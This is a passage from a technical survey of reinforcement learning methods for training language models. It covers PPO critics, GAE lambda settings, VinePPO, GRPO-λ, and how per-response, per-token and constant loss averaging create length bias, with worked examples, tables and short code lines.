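$\lambda$ determines how much a critic's errors bias the policy update. At $\lambda=1$ the prediction serves only as a baseline, so the average update is correct even if the critic is badly wrong. At $\lambda=0$ the advantage of every token before the last depends entirely on the critic. Because the prediction $\hat V_t$ depends on the token drawn, an error in it acts like a false reward for that token, and averaging over more samples does not remove it. If the critic predicts 0.5 at every point of the four-token response, $\lambda=0$ gives the first three tokens an advantage of 0 and the last one −0.5, so the slip gets no penalty in this response or any other.

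Schulman and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between bias and variance, in which more samples can reduce only the variance. They note that $\gamma<1$ biases the gradient regardless of the critic's accuracy, while $\lambda<1$ does so only when the critic is inaccurate.

The choice of $\lambda$ matters more for longer responses. At $\lambda=0.95$, the weights decay over about 20 tokens. For a token followed by 100 more, the outcome has a weight of only 0.006, and the rest of the weight falls on the critic's predictions. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried values from 0.95 to 1 and found that $\lambda=1$ worked best.

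One compromise ties $\lambda$ to the length $H$ of the response. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, use this rule, which comes from a PPO variant for long reasoning called VAPO:

$$\lambda(H)=1-\frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, a 4,000-token response gets $\lambda=0.9995$. The outcome has a weight of about 0.14 in the first token's advantage, and this weight is nearly the same for other response lengths. The weight is 0.51 for $\alpha=1.5$ and 0.00005 for $\alpha=0.1$.

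### When PPO broadcasts

At $\gamma=\lambda=1$, PPO's advantages vary along a response exactly as much as the critic's predictions do. If the response's reward is $R$ and the critic predicts the same value $v$ at every token, every token gets the advantage $R-v$, which is uniform broadcasting. The same happens if developers replace the critic with a single average. Many PPO programs then rescale the advantages across the batch to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which keeps equal advantages equal. In a common variation, the program reduces each token's reward by a penalty for diverging from the reference model, so the advantages differ between tokens even if the critic's predictions are constant.

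If the critic predicts the same value $v$ at every token and $\lambda<1$, the advantage shrinks towards the start of the response instead of being uniform. Every change $\delta_t$ is zero except the last, which is $R-v$, so token $t$ gets an advantage of $\lambda^{T-t}(R-v)$. At $\lambda=0.95$, the last 20 tokens of a long response receive about 64% of the total advantage, regardless of their content.

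Some algorithms use a critic and deliberately give every token the same advantage, as GRPO does. In *SPPO* (2026), a learned critic supplies one baseline for the whole response, so the algorithm needs only one response per prompt rather than a group.

### How accurate critics are

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad et al., 2024) measured the accuracy of PPO's critic. The paper trained DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, and split the model's solutions into reasoning steps. At each step, the model finished the solution 256 times, and the success rate was used as the true value. The critic's average error was 0.11, only somewhat better than the 0.15 for GRPO's group average, which is the same at every step.

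The critic did worse at ranking steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic rated the best one highest. For most of training, it did little better than random choice. Its errors also grew towards the end of solutions. The researchers suggest this is because openings resemble the training data, while later steps are more varied.

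However, the critic was well trained by the standard measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in the true values. A critic can score well on this measure by recognizing which problems are easy, even if its values are a poor guide to which steps helped.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on math problems and estimated true values by sampling 128 to 256 continuations from each of 19 points in a response. The true values often jumped from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions hardly moved. During training, the critic became better at telling successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each response. The paper calls this value flattening. Because the training used $\gamma=\lambda=1$, a flattened critic gives every token in a response nearly the same advantage, which is close to uniform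 broadcasting.

Their explanation starts from the critic's loss. For predictions $v_t$ with mean $\bar v$ over a response,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-\bar v)^2$$

The second term penalizes any variation in the critic's predictions within the response. They also found that neighboring positions, which share nearly all their text, produce nearly identical updates to the critic. The penalty is not a full explanation, because the loss averaged over unlimited responses is still lowest when each prediction equals the true value. But in practice, long partial responses almost never recur, so the critic has to generalize from a single outcome for each.

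Their remedy, SP³O, trains the critic at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through a response, with a fourth near the end of very long ones. This reduced the critic's squared error by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points. Average accuracy on seven math benchmarks changed as follows:

| Model | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |

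At $\lambda=1$ the critic does not affect the average update on freshly sampled responses, so a better critic should help mainly by reducing noise. The gain was much smaller on the larger model. Using three points at random positions gave a score of 36.6 on the smaller model, slightly below ordinary PPO, even though this also applies the variation penalty to only three predictions. So the spacing of the points matters, and the penalty explains only part of the flattening.

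### Replacing the critic with extra samples

VinePPO estimates values without a critic, since the model can generate endings from any partial response. At every reasoning step, it samples $K$ endings, normally nine, and takes their average reward as the value. The advantage is the difference between two successive values, which is the $\lambda=0$ formula with sampled values in place of predictions. These estimates are unbiased for any $K$, so a critic's errors no longer enter the update. All tokens within a step still share one advantage, so VinePPO broadcasts it over a sentence or a line instead of a whole response.

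Sampled values are also noisy. When the chance of success is 0.5, an average of $K = 9$ sampled completions is typically off by 0.17, and the difference between two such averages is typically off by 0.24. The broadcast advantage on such a prompt is always $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, so even a small $K$ gives a useful signal.

On MATH, VinePPO brought DeepSeekMath 7B to 46.0% accuracy, compared with 42.8% for PPO and 36.4% for GRPO. With the 1.1-billion-parameter RhoMath, the scores were 23.0%, 18.1% and 17.8%, and VinePPO reached 19.9% with only one extra ending per step. PPO and VinePPO shared all settings except the source of the values, so comparing them isolates the effect of better credit assignment. The comparison with GRPO is less controlled, because Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned PPO's settings extensively and then, for GRPO, tuned mainly the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

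The extra sampling slows each training step from about 312 to 583 seconds for the 7B model and from about 80 to 380 seconds for the smaller one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best MATH accuracy sooner in total time, 1.5 times faster with the 7B model and 3.0 times faster with the smaller one. Those responses were at most 1,024 tokens long. Sampling endings at every reasoning step takes much more compute when a response runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

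### Reweighting by position: GRPO-λ

*GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) proposes a middle course that needs neither a critic nor extra samples. (It is unrelated to Sullivan and Koller's λ-GRPO.) It rearranges the GAE sum so that each change $\delta_t$ multiplies the gradients of the current token and all earlier ones, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ for each token further back. It then replaces $\delta_t$, which would require a critic, with GRPO's advantage $\hat A_i$ for the whole response.

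Since $\hat A_i$ is the same at every position, the sum has a simple form. At the first update after sampling, and without clipping, the token at position $t$ receives

$$\hat A_i\,\frac{1-\lambda^{T-t+1}}{1-\lambda}$$

At $\lambda=0$, the method is ordinary GRPO. At $\lambda=0.99$, the preferred value, the last token gets a weight of 1, a token followed by 100 others gets about 64, and tokens far from the end approach 100. The weight depends only on position. A mistake and a key insight at the same place in equally long successful responses get the same credit, so the method can't identify which token helped.

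Averaged over four training datasets and five math benchmarks, GRPO-λ scored higher than GRPO on all four models:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO-λ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 33.4 | 34.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 33.5 | 36.3 |
| R1-Distill-LLaMA, 3B | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 42.9 | 45.1 |

The abstract gives a gain of 4.5 points for the 7B model, about twice the 2.2-point average here. It is also unclear whether better credit assignment caused the gains. A variant that gives more weight in the loss to later tokens, instead of earlier ones, performed about as well on average. GRPO-λ also limits negative advantages to −0.1, which greatly reduces the effect of wrong responses on the update. Parthasarathi and colleagues report that training was less stable than with GRPO and that the policy moved further from the reference model.

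### Whether a critic is worth its cost

The critic's clearest drawback is its memory use. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the critic for a 7B model at 112 GB, including its optimizer's data, which doubles PPO's use of GPU memory. Each training step also has to run and update the critic. The critic can provide information about individual tokens that an outcome reward lacks, but its predictions may vary too little between tokens to do so.

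Critics have nevertheless returned in 2026, largely because of agent tasks, in which a model issues commands and reads the results over many turns. GRPO has to wait for every response in a group to finish, and on these tasks the finishing times can vary widely. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces SAO, which trains on one response per prompt and uses a critic for the baseline. The paper attributes instability to how the policy and the critic depend on each other, and reports much larger gradients in the critic than in the policy. SAO updates the two at different rates, trains only some of the critic's layers, and pretrains the critic on a large amount of data. *Li²SAO* (2026) treats the errors of a critic without this pretraining as the main problem. SAO also skips text from the environment when computing GAE, since the model did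 not choose those tokens.

Training with one response per prompt does not strictly require a critic. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) does it without one in long asynchronous runs. It argues against sampling a group of $G$ responses to each prompt because the same number of responses could cover $G$ different prompts.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) argues instead that instability comes from how developers optimize critics and is not inherent to them. Its experiment used the calibrated prediction of a frozen critic from a PPO run as the only reward for further training. When that prediction was rounded to right or wrong, the policy matched ordinary PPO on responses of up to 5,120 tokens. The critic also judged unfinished responses about as accurately as finished ones, so it evidently learns a good deal about whether a response will succeed. This is compatible with value flattening, because a critic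 can rank whole responses well and still miss the step where one went wrong.

Wei and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They measure how well an update's direction matches the true policy gradient, using the cosine of the angle between the two. For a batch of $B$ responses it is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where $c$ is the match that an unlimited batch would reach and $\nu$ measures the noise. A critic lowers $\nu$, but with $\lambda<1$ its errors also lower $c$. As an illustration, suppose GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=4{,}000$, and PPO has $c=0.9$ and $\nu=1{,}000$. With 128 responses, PPO reaches a cosine of 0.30 and GRPO 0.18. GRPO overtakes PPO at about 11,800 responses.

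In the language-model experiments, PPO's lead over GRPO disappeared as batches grew. On math problems with Qwen2.5-3B, the best PPO variant led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batches of 4 and 16 responses, but GRPO tied or led every PPO variant at 1,024 and 4,096. On terminal tasks, in which Qwen3.5-4B ran commands for up to 64 turns, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. In simulated control tasks, GRPO generally needed larger batches to catch up as episodes grew longer. In one of these tasks, GRPO overtook the PPO variant that relied most on its critic at a batch of 4 when episodes lasted 5 actions, but at a batch of 65,536 when they lasted 200.

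The extra compute was worthwhile only at small batches. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per batch matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 responses, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute. These critics could see the reference solution or the hidden tests, which many critics cannot. PPO used one response per prompt and GRPO up to 16, so PPO covered more problems at equal batch sizes. The terminal results come from a single training run per setting.

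In the control tasks, Wei and colleagues also tested PPO at $\lambda=1$, where the critic acts only as a baseline. On a scale from 0 to 1, this version scored within 0.004 of the variant with $\alpha=1.5$ at every batch size, so mixing in a small amount of the critic's later predictions added almost nothing to the score.

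## Three ways to average the loss over tokens and responses

Whether the advantages come from a group's mean or from a critic, each token has a loss $\ell_{i,t}$, and we average these losses into one number per batch to compute a gradient. The choice of averaging rule matters a lot under uniform broadcasting. All tokens in a response share one advantage, so the rule alone determines how much a token in a short response counts compared with a token in a long one.

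### The formulas and their weights

The original GRPO objective uses per-response averaging, first over the tokens of each response and then over the group:

$$J_{\text{response}}=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\ell_{i,t}$$

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, replaces this with per-token averaging. It pools the tokens of all the responses and averages once:

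$$J_{\text{token}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\ell_{i,t},\qquad N=\sum_{i=1}^{G}|o_i|$$

Liu and colleagues proposed constant scaling as part of Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It adds up the values of all tokens and divides by a number that does not depend on how long the responses turned out to be:

$$J_{\text{constant}}=\frac{1}{GL}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\ell_{i,t}$$

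Here $L$ is usually the maximum number of tokens the model may generate. Liu and colleagues note that other constants also work and only change the size of the gradient.

The weights follow directly from the formulas:

| Rule | Weight of one token | Weight of a whole response |
|---|---|---|
| Per-response averaging | $1/(G\,\lvert o_i\rvert)$ | $1/G$ |
| Per-token averaging | $1/N$ | $\lvert o_i\rvert/N$ |
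| Constant scaling | $1/(GL)$ | $\lvert o_i\rvert/(GL)$ |

Per-response averaging gives every response the same total weight, split evenly among its tokens. If two responses have the same advantage, a token in response $i$ gets $|o_j|/|o_i|$ times the weight of a token in response $j$ (*Falcon Perception-HD*, 2026). The other two rules give every token in a group the same weight, so a response's total weight grows with its length. *DAPO* drops per-response averaging partly so that a pattern that raises or lowers the reward is reinforced or discouraged as strongly in a long response as in a short one.

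### A group of four responses

Suppose a model answers a prompt four times. Two responses are correct, with 100 and 300 tokens, and two are wrong, with 200 and 600 tokens. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and GRPO's advantages are +1 for the correct responses and −1 for the wrong ones. The table gives the weights for each rule, with $L=1{,}000$ for constant scaling.

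| Response | Advantage | Per-response: token | Per-response: whole | Per-token: token | Per-token: whole | Constant: token | Constant: whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.00083 | 0.083 | 0.00025 | 0.025 |
| Correct, 300 tokens | +1 | 0.00083 | 0.25 | 0.00083 | 0.25 | 0.00025 | 0.075 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −1 | 0.00125 | 0.25 | 0.00083 | 0.167 | 0.00025 | 0.05 |
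| Wrong, 600 tokens | −1 | 0.00042 | 0.25 | 0.00083 | 0.5 | 0.00025 | 0.15 |

Per-response averaging weights a token in the shortest response six times as heavily as a token in the longest one, and it gives correct and wrong responses half of the total weight each. Per-token averaging gives every token a weight of 1/1200, so the wrong responses, which contain 800 of the 1,200 tokens, get two thirds of the total weight. Constant scaling keeps these proportions, but each weight is 0.3 times as large because the average response has 300 tokens and $L$ is 1,000.

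The two-thirds share does not depend on the even split between correct and wrong responses. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, rearrange the per-token objective for rewards of 0 and 1. With $k$ correct responses in the group, it is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\left(\bar T_+\,\bar\delta_+-\bar T_-\,\bar\delta_-\right)$$

where $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ are the average lengths of the correct and the wrong responses, and $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ are the average token terms on each side with the advantage taken out. If only a few responses are correct, their larger advantages exactly make up for their small number. The balance between the two sides then depends only on the average lengths, and wrong responses that are twice as long always pull twice as hard.

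Wrong responses are often longer. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 500 competition problems and found that its wrong responses averaged about 8,200 characters, compared with about 5,000 for its correct ones. At that ratio, per-token averaging would give wrong responses about 62% of the weight in a group with equal numbers of each. But these averages mix easy and hard problems, and Liu and colleagues suspect that much of the gap exists because hard problems both need longer answers and produce more errors. The gap within a single group could be smaller.

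Huang and colleagues propose a fourth rule, Balanced Aggregation, which averages the loss separately over the tokens of the correct responses and the tokens of the wrong responses, then weights each average by its group's share of the responses. In the example, each correct token gets $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1{400}=0.00125$ and each wrong token gets $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1{800}=0.000625$. The two groups have equal total weight, as under per-response averaging, but tokens within a group still count equally.

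Changing the baseline can produce the same balance. verl, an open-source library for this kind of training, includes an estimator that weights each reward by the length of its response when it computes the group's average. In the example, this makes the baseline 400/1,200, or one third, instead of one half. Before any division by the standard deviation, tokens in correct responses get +0.67 and tokens in wrong ones get −0.33, the same two-to-one ratio as in Balanced Aggregation. When rewards are 0 or 1, the two methods always give the same proportions within a group.

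### Weights across prompts

Per-token averaging and constant scaling give tokens the same relative weights within a group, but they can weight prompts differently. Suppose the first prompt's responses total 1,200 tokens, and a second prompt has four short responses totaling 400. The formula in *DAPO* divides each group by its own token count, so both prompts have the same total weight, and a token from the short group counts three times as much as a token from the long one. Constant scaling gives every token the same weight, so the first prompt counts three times as much as the second.

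Many programs divide by the token count of the whole batch instead of the group. Every token in the batch then gets weight 1/1600, so the relative weights match constant scaling across prompts as well as within them. The two methods differ only by an overall factor that changes from batch to batch. If responses double in length during training, each token's weight halves under batch-wide averaging but stays the same under constant scaling.

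### A family between the rules

Per-response averaging and constant scaling are two points on a scale. Take the average token value of each response and weight it by the response's length to some power $\alpha$:

$$J_\alpha=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\frac{|o_i|}{L}\right)^{\alpha}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\ell_{i,t}$$

At $\alpha=0$ the extra factor is 1, which gives per-response averaging. At $\alpha=1$ the response's length cancels and leaves constant scaling. A single token's weight is proportional to $|o_i|^{\alpha-1}$. The shares of the four responses change with $\alpha$ as follows:

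| Response | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | 25% | 15% | 8% |
| Correct, 300 tokens | 25% | 26% | 25% |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | 25% | 21% | 17% |
| Wrong, 600 tokens | 25% | 37% | 50% |

The gradient of a response's log-probability typically grows with the square root of the response's length, so multiplying it by the token weight gives a gradient with size proportional to $|o_i|^{\alpha-1/2}$. At $\alpha=0.5$, long and short responses therefore contribute gradients of about the same size. At $\alpha=1$, the 600-token response's gradient is typically about 2.4 times as large as the 100-token response's, and at $\alpha=0$ it is about 40% as large. This assumes that tokens in long and short responses have similar gradients on average.

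Some algorithms hide the division by length in a less obvious place. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) replaces the token-by-token probability ratios with a single ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

The exponent keeps the ratio near 1 for long responses. It also makes the gradient of $s_i$ equal to $s_i$ times the average of the tokens' log-probability gradients, so GSPO is at $\alpha=0$ even though its loss doesn't explicitly average over tokens. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) multiplies each response's GSPO loss by the response's length, which moves it to $\alpha=1$.

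*Unifying the GRPO Frameworks with Learnable Token Preferences* (2025) puts GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO into one framework with a parameter $\lambda$ that adjusts the preference for response length. Positive values favor longer responses, negative values favor shorter ones, and zero is neutral. This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in PPO's advantage estimates.

### Dividing by the standard deviation is a separate choice

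Dr. GRPO drops two divisions that are often called normalization, one by response length and one by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dividing by length changes the relative weights of responses within a group. The standard deviation is the same for the whole group, so dividing by it only changes how much that prompt counts relative to other prompts.

Liu and colleagues call the resulting extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a difficulty bias. They point out that reinforcement learning programs also commonly normalize advantages, but usually across an entire batch. Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation scales every prompt by the same factor, so the prompts' relative weights don't change.

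The averaging rule and the treatment of the standard deviation can be combined freely, and training libraries offer them as separate settings. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the GRPO documentation for its TRL library, lists three options for the standard deviation: compute it per group, compute it over the whole batch, or leave it out. Choosing the loss type named after Dr. GRPO changes only the averaging, so rewards are still divided by the group's standard deviation unless the user turns that off as well. In AReaL, another training library, the Dr. GRPO label refers to how the advantage is normalized instead. inclusionAI's page *Group Relative Policy Optimization Done Right (Dr.GRPO)* lists only the levels for computing the advantage's mean and standard deviation as parameters that differ from GRPO. Two runs labeled Dr. GRPO may therefore use different algorithms.

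Shen and colleagues describe removing both divisions in Dr. GRPO as a tradeoff that reduces bias but increases gradient variance. One source of this variance is that, at $\alpha=1$ in the family above, the longest responses produce the largest gradients and hence most of the noise.

### From formula to code

Programs store the token values of a batch in a rectangular table with one row per response. Because responses differ in length, the program fills the short rows with padding and keeps a second table, the mask, with 1 for real tokens and 0 for padding. The four responses occupy 4 rows and 600 columns, or 2,400 cells, of which 1,200 hold real tokens. The averaging rules then differ by only a few characters:

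```
per_token    = (loss * mask).sum() / mask.sum()
per_response = ((loss * mask).sum(-1) / mask.sum(-1)).mean()
constant     = ((loss * mask).sum(-1) / MAX_TOKENS).mean()
```

Here `sum(-1)` adds along each row, and `sum()` adds over the whole table. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in this kind of training, says most people don't know they are making this choice.

Liu and colleagues found in March 2025 that many people had been averaging the loss within each response without realizing it. PPO's objective, as they write it for language models, is a plain sum over a response's tokens. They checked five popular open-source PPO implementations (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero), and all five divided the loss by the response length. The practice predates GRPO. They suspect it comes from pretraining code, which packs text into blocks of a fixed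 length. Dividing by the block length there scales the loss by a constant, but the same line of code applied to responses of varying length averages the loss within each response.

verl's constant scaling divides the loss by a number the user can set or, if none is set, by the width of the padded batch. If the program trims each batch to its longest response, this width changes during training, so the divisor is no longer constant. The code's documentation therefore advises setting a fixed value.

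When a batch is too large for one processor, the program splits it into microbatches, computes a loss for each, and combines the gradients. Averaging within each microbatch weights tokens unequally if the microbatches contain different numbers of tokens. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* gives the example of 16 tokens split into microbatches of 10 and 6. Averaging over each microbatch and then over the two gives each token in the larger one a weight of 1/20 and each token in the smaller one 1/12, instead of 1/16.

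In the group of four, the weights depend on which responses share a device. If one device holds the two correct responses and another the two wrong ones, averaging over each device's own tokens gives weights of 0.00125 and 0.000625, the same as Balanced Aggregation. If one device instead holds the 100- and 200-token responses and the other the 300- and 600-token ones, the weights are 0.00167 and 0.00056. With one response per device, the rule becomes per-response averaging, even though the code is written as a per-token average. TRL offers this local version as BNPO, and Hugging Face warns that its results can vary with the local batch size.

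The remedy is to count the tokens in the whole batch first and give that total to every microbatch. NeMo RL passes the total to its loss functions and then adds up the microbatch losses. verl raises an error if the total is missing in a run on several devices. It also multiplies each device's loss by the number of devices to offset the later averaging of gradients across them.

The averaging rule also affects the loss that a program reports. At the first step after sampling, every probability ratio is 1, so the loss is minus the weighted sum of the advantages. For the same model and responses, the loss in the example is 0 under per-response averaging, 0.33 under per-token averaging and 0.1 under constant scaling. None of these numbers measures success, so Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, advise against using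 the loss to monitor progress.

### Why overall scale barely matters and relative weights do

Most GRPO training uses the optimizer AdamW, which adjusts the step for each of the model's weights according to the recent size of its gradients. Leaving out weight decay, the step is

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of the gradient, $\hat v$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Multiplying all gradients by 10 makes both $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ ten times as large, so the step hardly changes.

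Fontana and colleagues prove this for a uniform rescaling of the rewards, under two conditions. One is that $\epsilon$ is negligible compared with $\sqrt{\hat v}$. PyTorch's default $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$, but some reinforcement learning programs use $10^{-5}$. Suppose a weight has a steady gradient of $10^{-4}$ under per-token averaging, and responses average 300 tokens. Switching to constant scaling with $L=8{,}192$ divides the gradient by about 27. With $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, the step stays within 0.3% of its previous size. With $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, the step falls from 91% of the learning rate to 27%.

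The other condition is that the loss contains no penalty for diverging from the reference model, because larger rewards would make such a penalty relatively weaker. This condition matters when scaling the rewards, including dividing them by a standard deviation, but not when dividing the loss by the constant $L$. In GRPO's formula the penalty is inside the average, so $L$ divides both terms and their ratio stays the same.

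AdamW largely cancels a change in the scale of the whole gradient, but not a change in the relative weights of responses, because it receives only the sum of all the tokens' gradients. In the group of four, switching from per-token averaging to constant scaling multiplies the whole gradient by 0.3, which AdamW largely undoes. Switching from per-response to per-token averaging raises the longest response's share of the weight from a quarter to a half, which AdamW does not undo. Similarly, dividing every prompt's advantages by the same standard deviation has little effect, but dividing each prompt's advantages by their own standard deviation changes the direction of the combined update.

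AdamW only partly compensates for a factor that varies between batches, such as the smaller weight per-token averaging gives each token when a batch has unusually long responses, because its running averages extend over many steps. Many programs also clip the gradient norm before passing the gradient to AdamW, so the overall scale affects how often clipping occurs.

### What current systems use

Per-token averaging over the whole batch is now the usual default in open-source libraries. TRL uses it by default, and Hugging Face advises against per-response averaging because of its length bias. verl's guide *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* explains that the original GRPO loss may be unstable with long reasoning, so verl's example scripts use per-token averaging. The library's *Trainer Interface* page gives the same default for the PPO loss. TRL and verl have both changed their defaults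 since Liu and colleagues examined their code. The *Loss Types* page of Swift, another open-source library, still describes per-response averaging as the standard GRPO implementation and offers per-token averaging and constant scaling as alternatives.

Some recent models and algorithms also still use per-response averaging. Fontana and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3.2, from the company that introduced GRPO, as dividing each token's weight by the response length but not by the standard deviation. Open-source libraries have mostly dropped the length division, while TRL still divides by the standard deviation. The DeepSeek-V3.2 formula also includes a mask that removes some tokens from the loss. Hugging Face describes one such filter from the DeepSeek-V3.2 paper, which excludes responses with negative advantages when the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated them.

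*Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) reports that FlashREINFORCE, which samples one response per prompt, also averages the loss over the tokens within each response. Its baseline is the mean reward over a batch of different prompts, so length affects the balance between prompts as well as between correct and wrong responses. SWE-2, another 2026 system, weights rewards by length when it computes the baseline, to reduce noise.

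## Length bias and the two meanings of unbiased

Critics call both per-response averaging and per-token averaging biased, but they use the word in two senses. In the statistical sense, an update is unbiased if its average over many samples points along the true gradient of the success rate. In the other sense, it is unbiased if every response has the same influence on it, whatever its length. Per-token averaging is unbiased only in the first sense, apart from a small error, and per-response averaging only in the second.

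### Dr. GRPO's argument

Liu and colleagues base their case for Dr. GRPO on how much each token receives after GRPO divides by response length. In the group of four responses from the previous section, each token of the 100-token correct response receives +0.01, and each token of the 300-token one receives +0.0033. The tokens of the wrong responses receive −0.005 at 200 tokens and −0.0017 at 600. They conclude that the policy learns to favor shorter responses when they are correct and longer ones when they are wrong. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, which many researchers read as a sign that it was developing skills such as self-reflection. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may explain part of this growth.

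The division also matters when the better responses are longer. *Falcon Perception-HD* describes a model that detects every object in crowded images. A response that finds about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, and one that stops early may be a tenth as long. Each token in the long response then has a tenth of the weight of a token in the short one. Early in training, short responses were also more likely to have positive advantages, and together these effects pushed the model towards detecting fewer objects.

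### The push on a token that changes only the length

Dr. GRPO's argument compares whole responses, but training acts on one token choice at a time. Suppose the model has written part of a response and has a chance of success $V$ from there. Its next token affects only the length, for example by starting the answer now or by restating the problem first. Let $T$ be the final length of the response, and let $w$ be the weight of each of its tokens, which is proportional to $1/T$ under per-response averaging. If the reward is independent of the length once the model has drawn token $v$, the average amount that $v$ receives is

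$$\mathbb{E}[w(R-b)\mid v]=(V-b)\,\mathbb{E}[w\mid v]$$

An amount common to all candidate tokens has no effect on the average update, so only the difference from the candidates' average matters:

$$\text{net push on }v=(V-b)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[w\mid v]-\mathbb{E}[w]\big)$$

With a constant weight the second bracket is zero, so the choice gets no push. Under per-response averaging, tokens that lead to longer responses have a smaller expected weight. These tokens gain probability where $V$ is below the baseline and lose it where $V$ is above. The model therefore learns to write longer responses when it is probably failing and shorter ones when it is probably succeeding, although neither changes its success rate.

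For example, suppose the baseline is 0.5 and the model is equally likely to finish at 200 tokens or at 600. If the chance of success is 0.3 at both lengths, the expected advantage divided by length is $-0.2/200=-0.001$ for the short option and $-0.2/600=-0.00033$ for the long one. The long option is therefore 0.00033 above their average, and the short one is 0.00033 below it. If the chance of success is 0.7, the short option is above the average and the long one is below it, by the same amounts.

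The baseline determines where in a response the push appears. GRPO's group mean estimates the prompt's own success rate, so $V$ and $b$ are about equal at the first token and separate only as the text becomes more or less promising than usual for that prompt. A baseline averaged over different prompts, as in FlashREINFORCE, is above $V$ from the first token of a hard prompt and below it on an easy one. Per-response averaging then favors long responses on hard prompts in general. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* states that high accuracy shortens responses and low accuracy lengthens them. That is true with a baseline shared across prompts, but with GRPO's group mean, low accuracy alone has no such effect because the few correct responses get large advantages that offset the negative advantages of the many wrong ones.

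Per-token averaging still has a small length bias of the same kind, because the total $N$ that divides the loss includes the response's own tokens. If the other three responses in a group have 1,000 tokens between them, extending the fourth from 200 to 600 tokens lowers the weight of each of its tokens by 25%, compared with 67% under per-response averaging. Dividing by the token count of a whole batch makes the effect negligible.

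The independence assumption often fails because incorrect responses tend to be longer. Suppose the model could open any of the four responses with a 100-token preamble that doesn't affect success. Under per-response averaging, the average of advantage divided by length is 0.0017 without the preamble and 0.0007 with it. The model therefore learns to drop the preamble, even though $V$ equals the baseline at that point. If the correct responses were longer, the model would learn to add it.

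Schwab derives a general formula that gives the same result. For one prompt, with $\mathbb{E}[wR]$ and $\mathbb{E}[w]$ averaged over all responses, the average update is

$$\nabla\mathbb{E}[wR]-b\,\nabla\mathbb{E}[w]$$

When a token affects only the length and the reward is independent of it, the first gradient is $V$ times the second, which leaves $(V-b)\nabla\mathbb{E}[w]$. For rewards of 0 and 1 and a baseline equal to the success rate $J$, Schwab also splits the update into two parts:

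$$c\,\nabla J+J(1-J)\,(C_+-C_-)$$

Here $c$ is positive, and $C_+$ and $C_-$ are the covariances between a response's weight and its log-probability gradient over correct and wrong responses, respectively. For a token that affects only the length, the first part is zero. Correct responses pass through this point $V/J$ times as often as responses in general, and wrong ones $(1-V)/(1-J)$ times as often. Multiplying the difference of these two ratios by $J(1-J)$ gives $V-J$, which is again the distance from the baseline.

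These formulas contradict the claim in *RL in Name Only* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) that responses grow mainly because the advantage is distributed uniformly, which rewards every token regardless of the reward still to come. With an outcome reward, the reward still to come is the same at every token, and a uniform advantage with a constant weight gives no push, on average, to a token that affects only the length. Elsewhere, the paper attributes the growth to uniform credit combined with division by length, and the derivation supports that narrower claim.

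### When the biased update lowers the success rate

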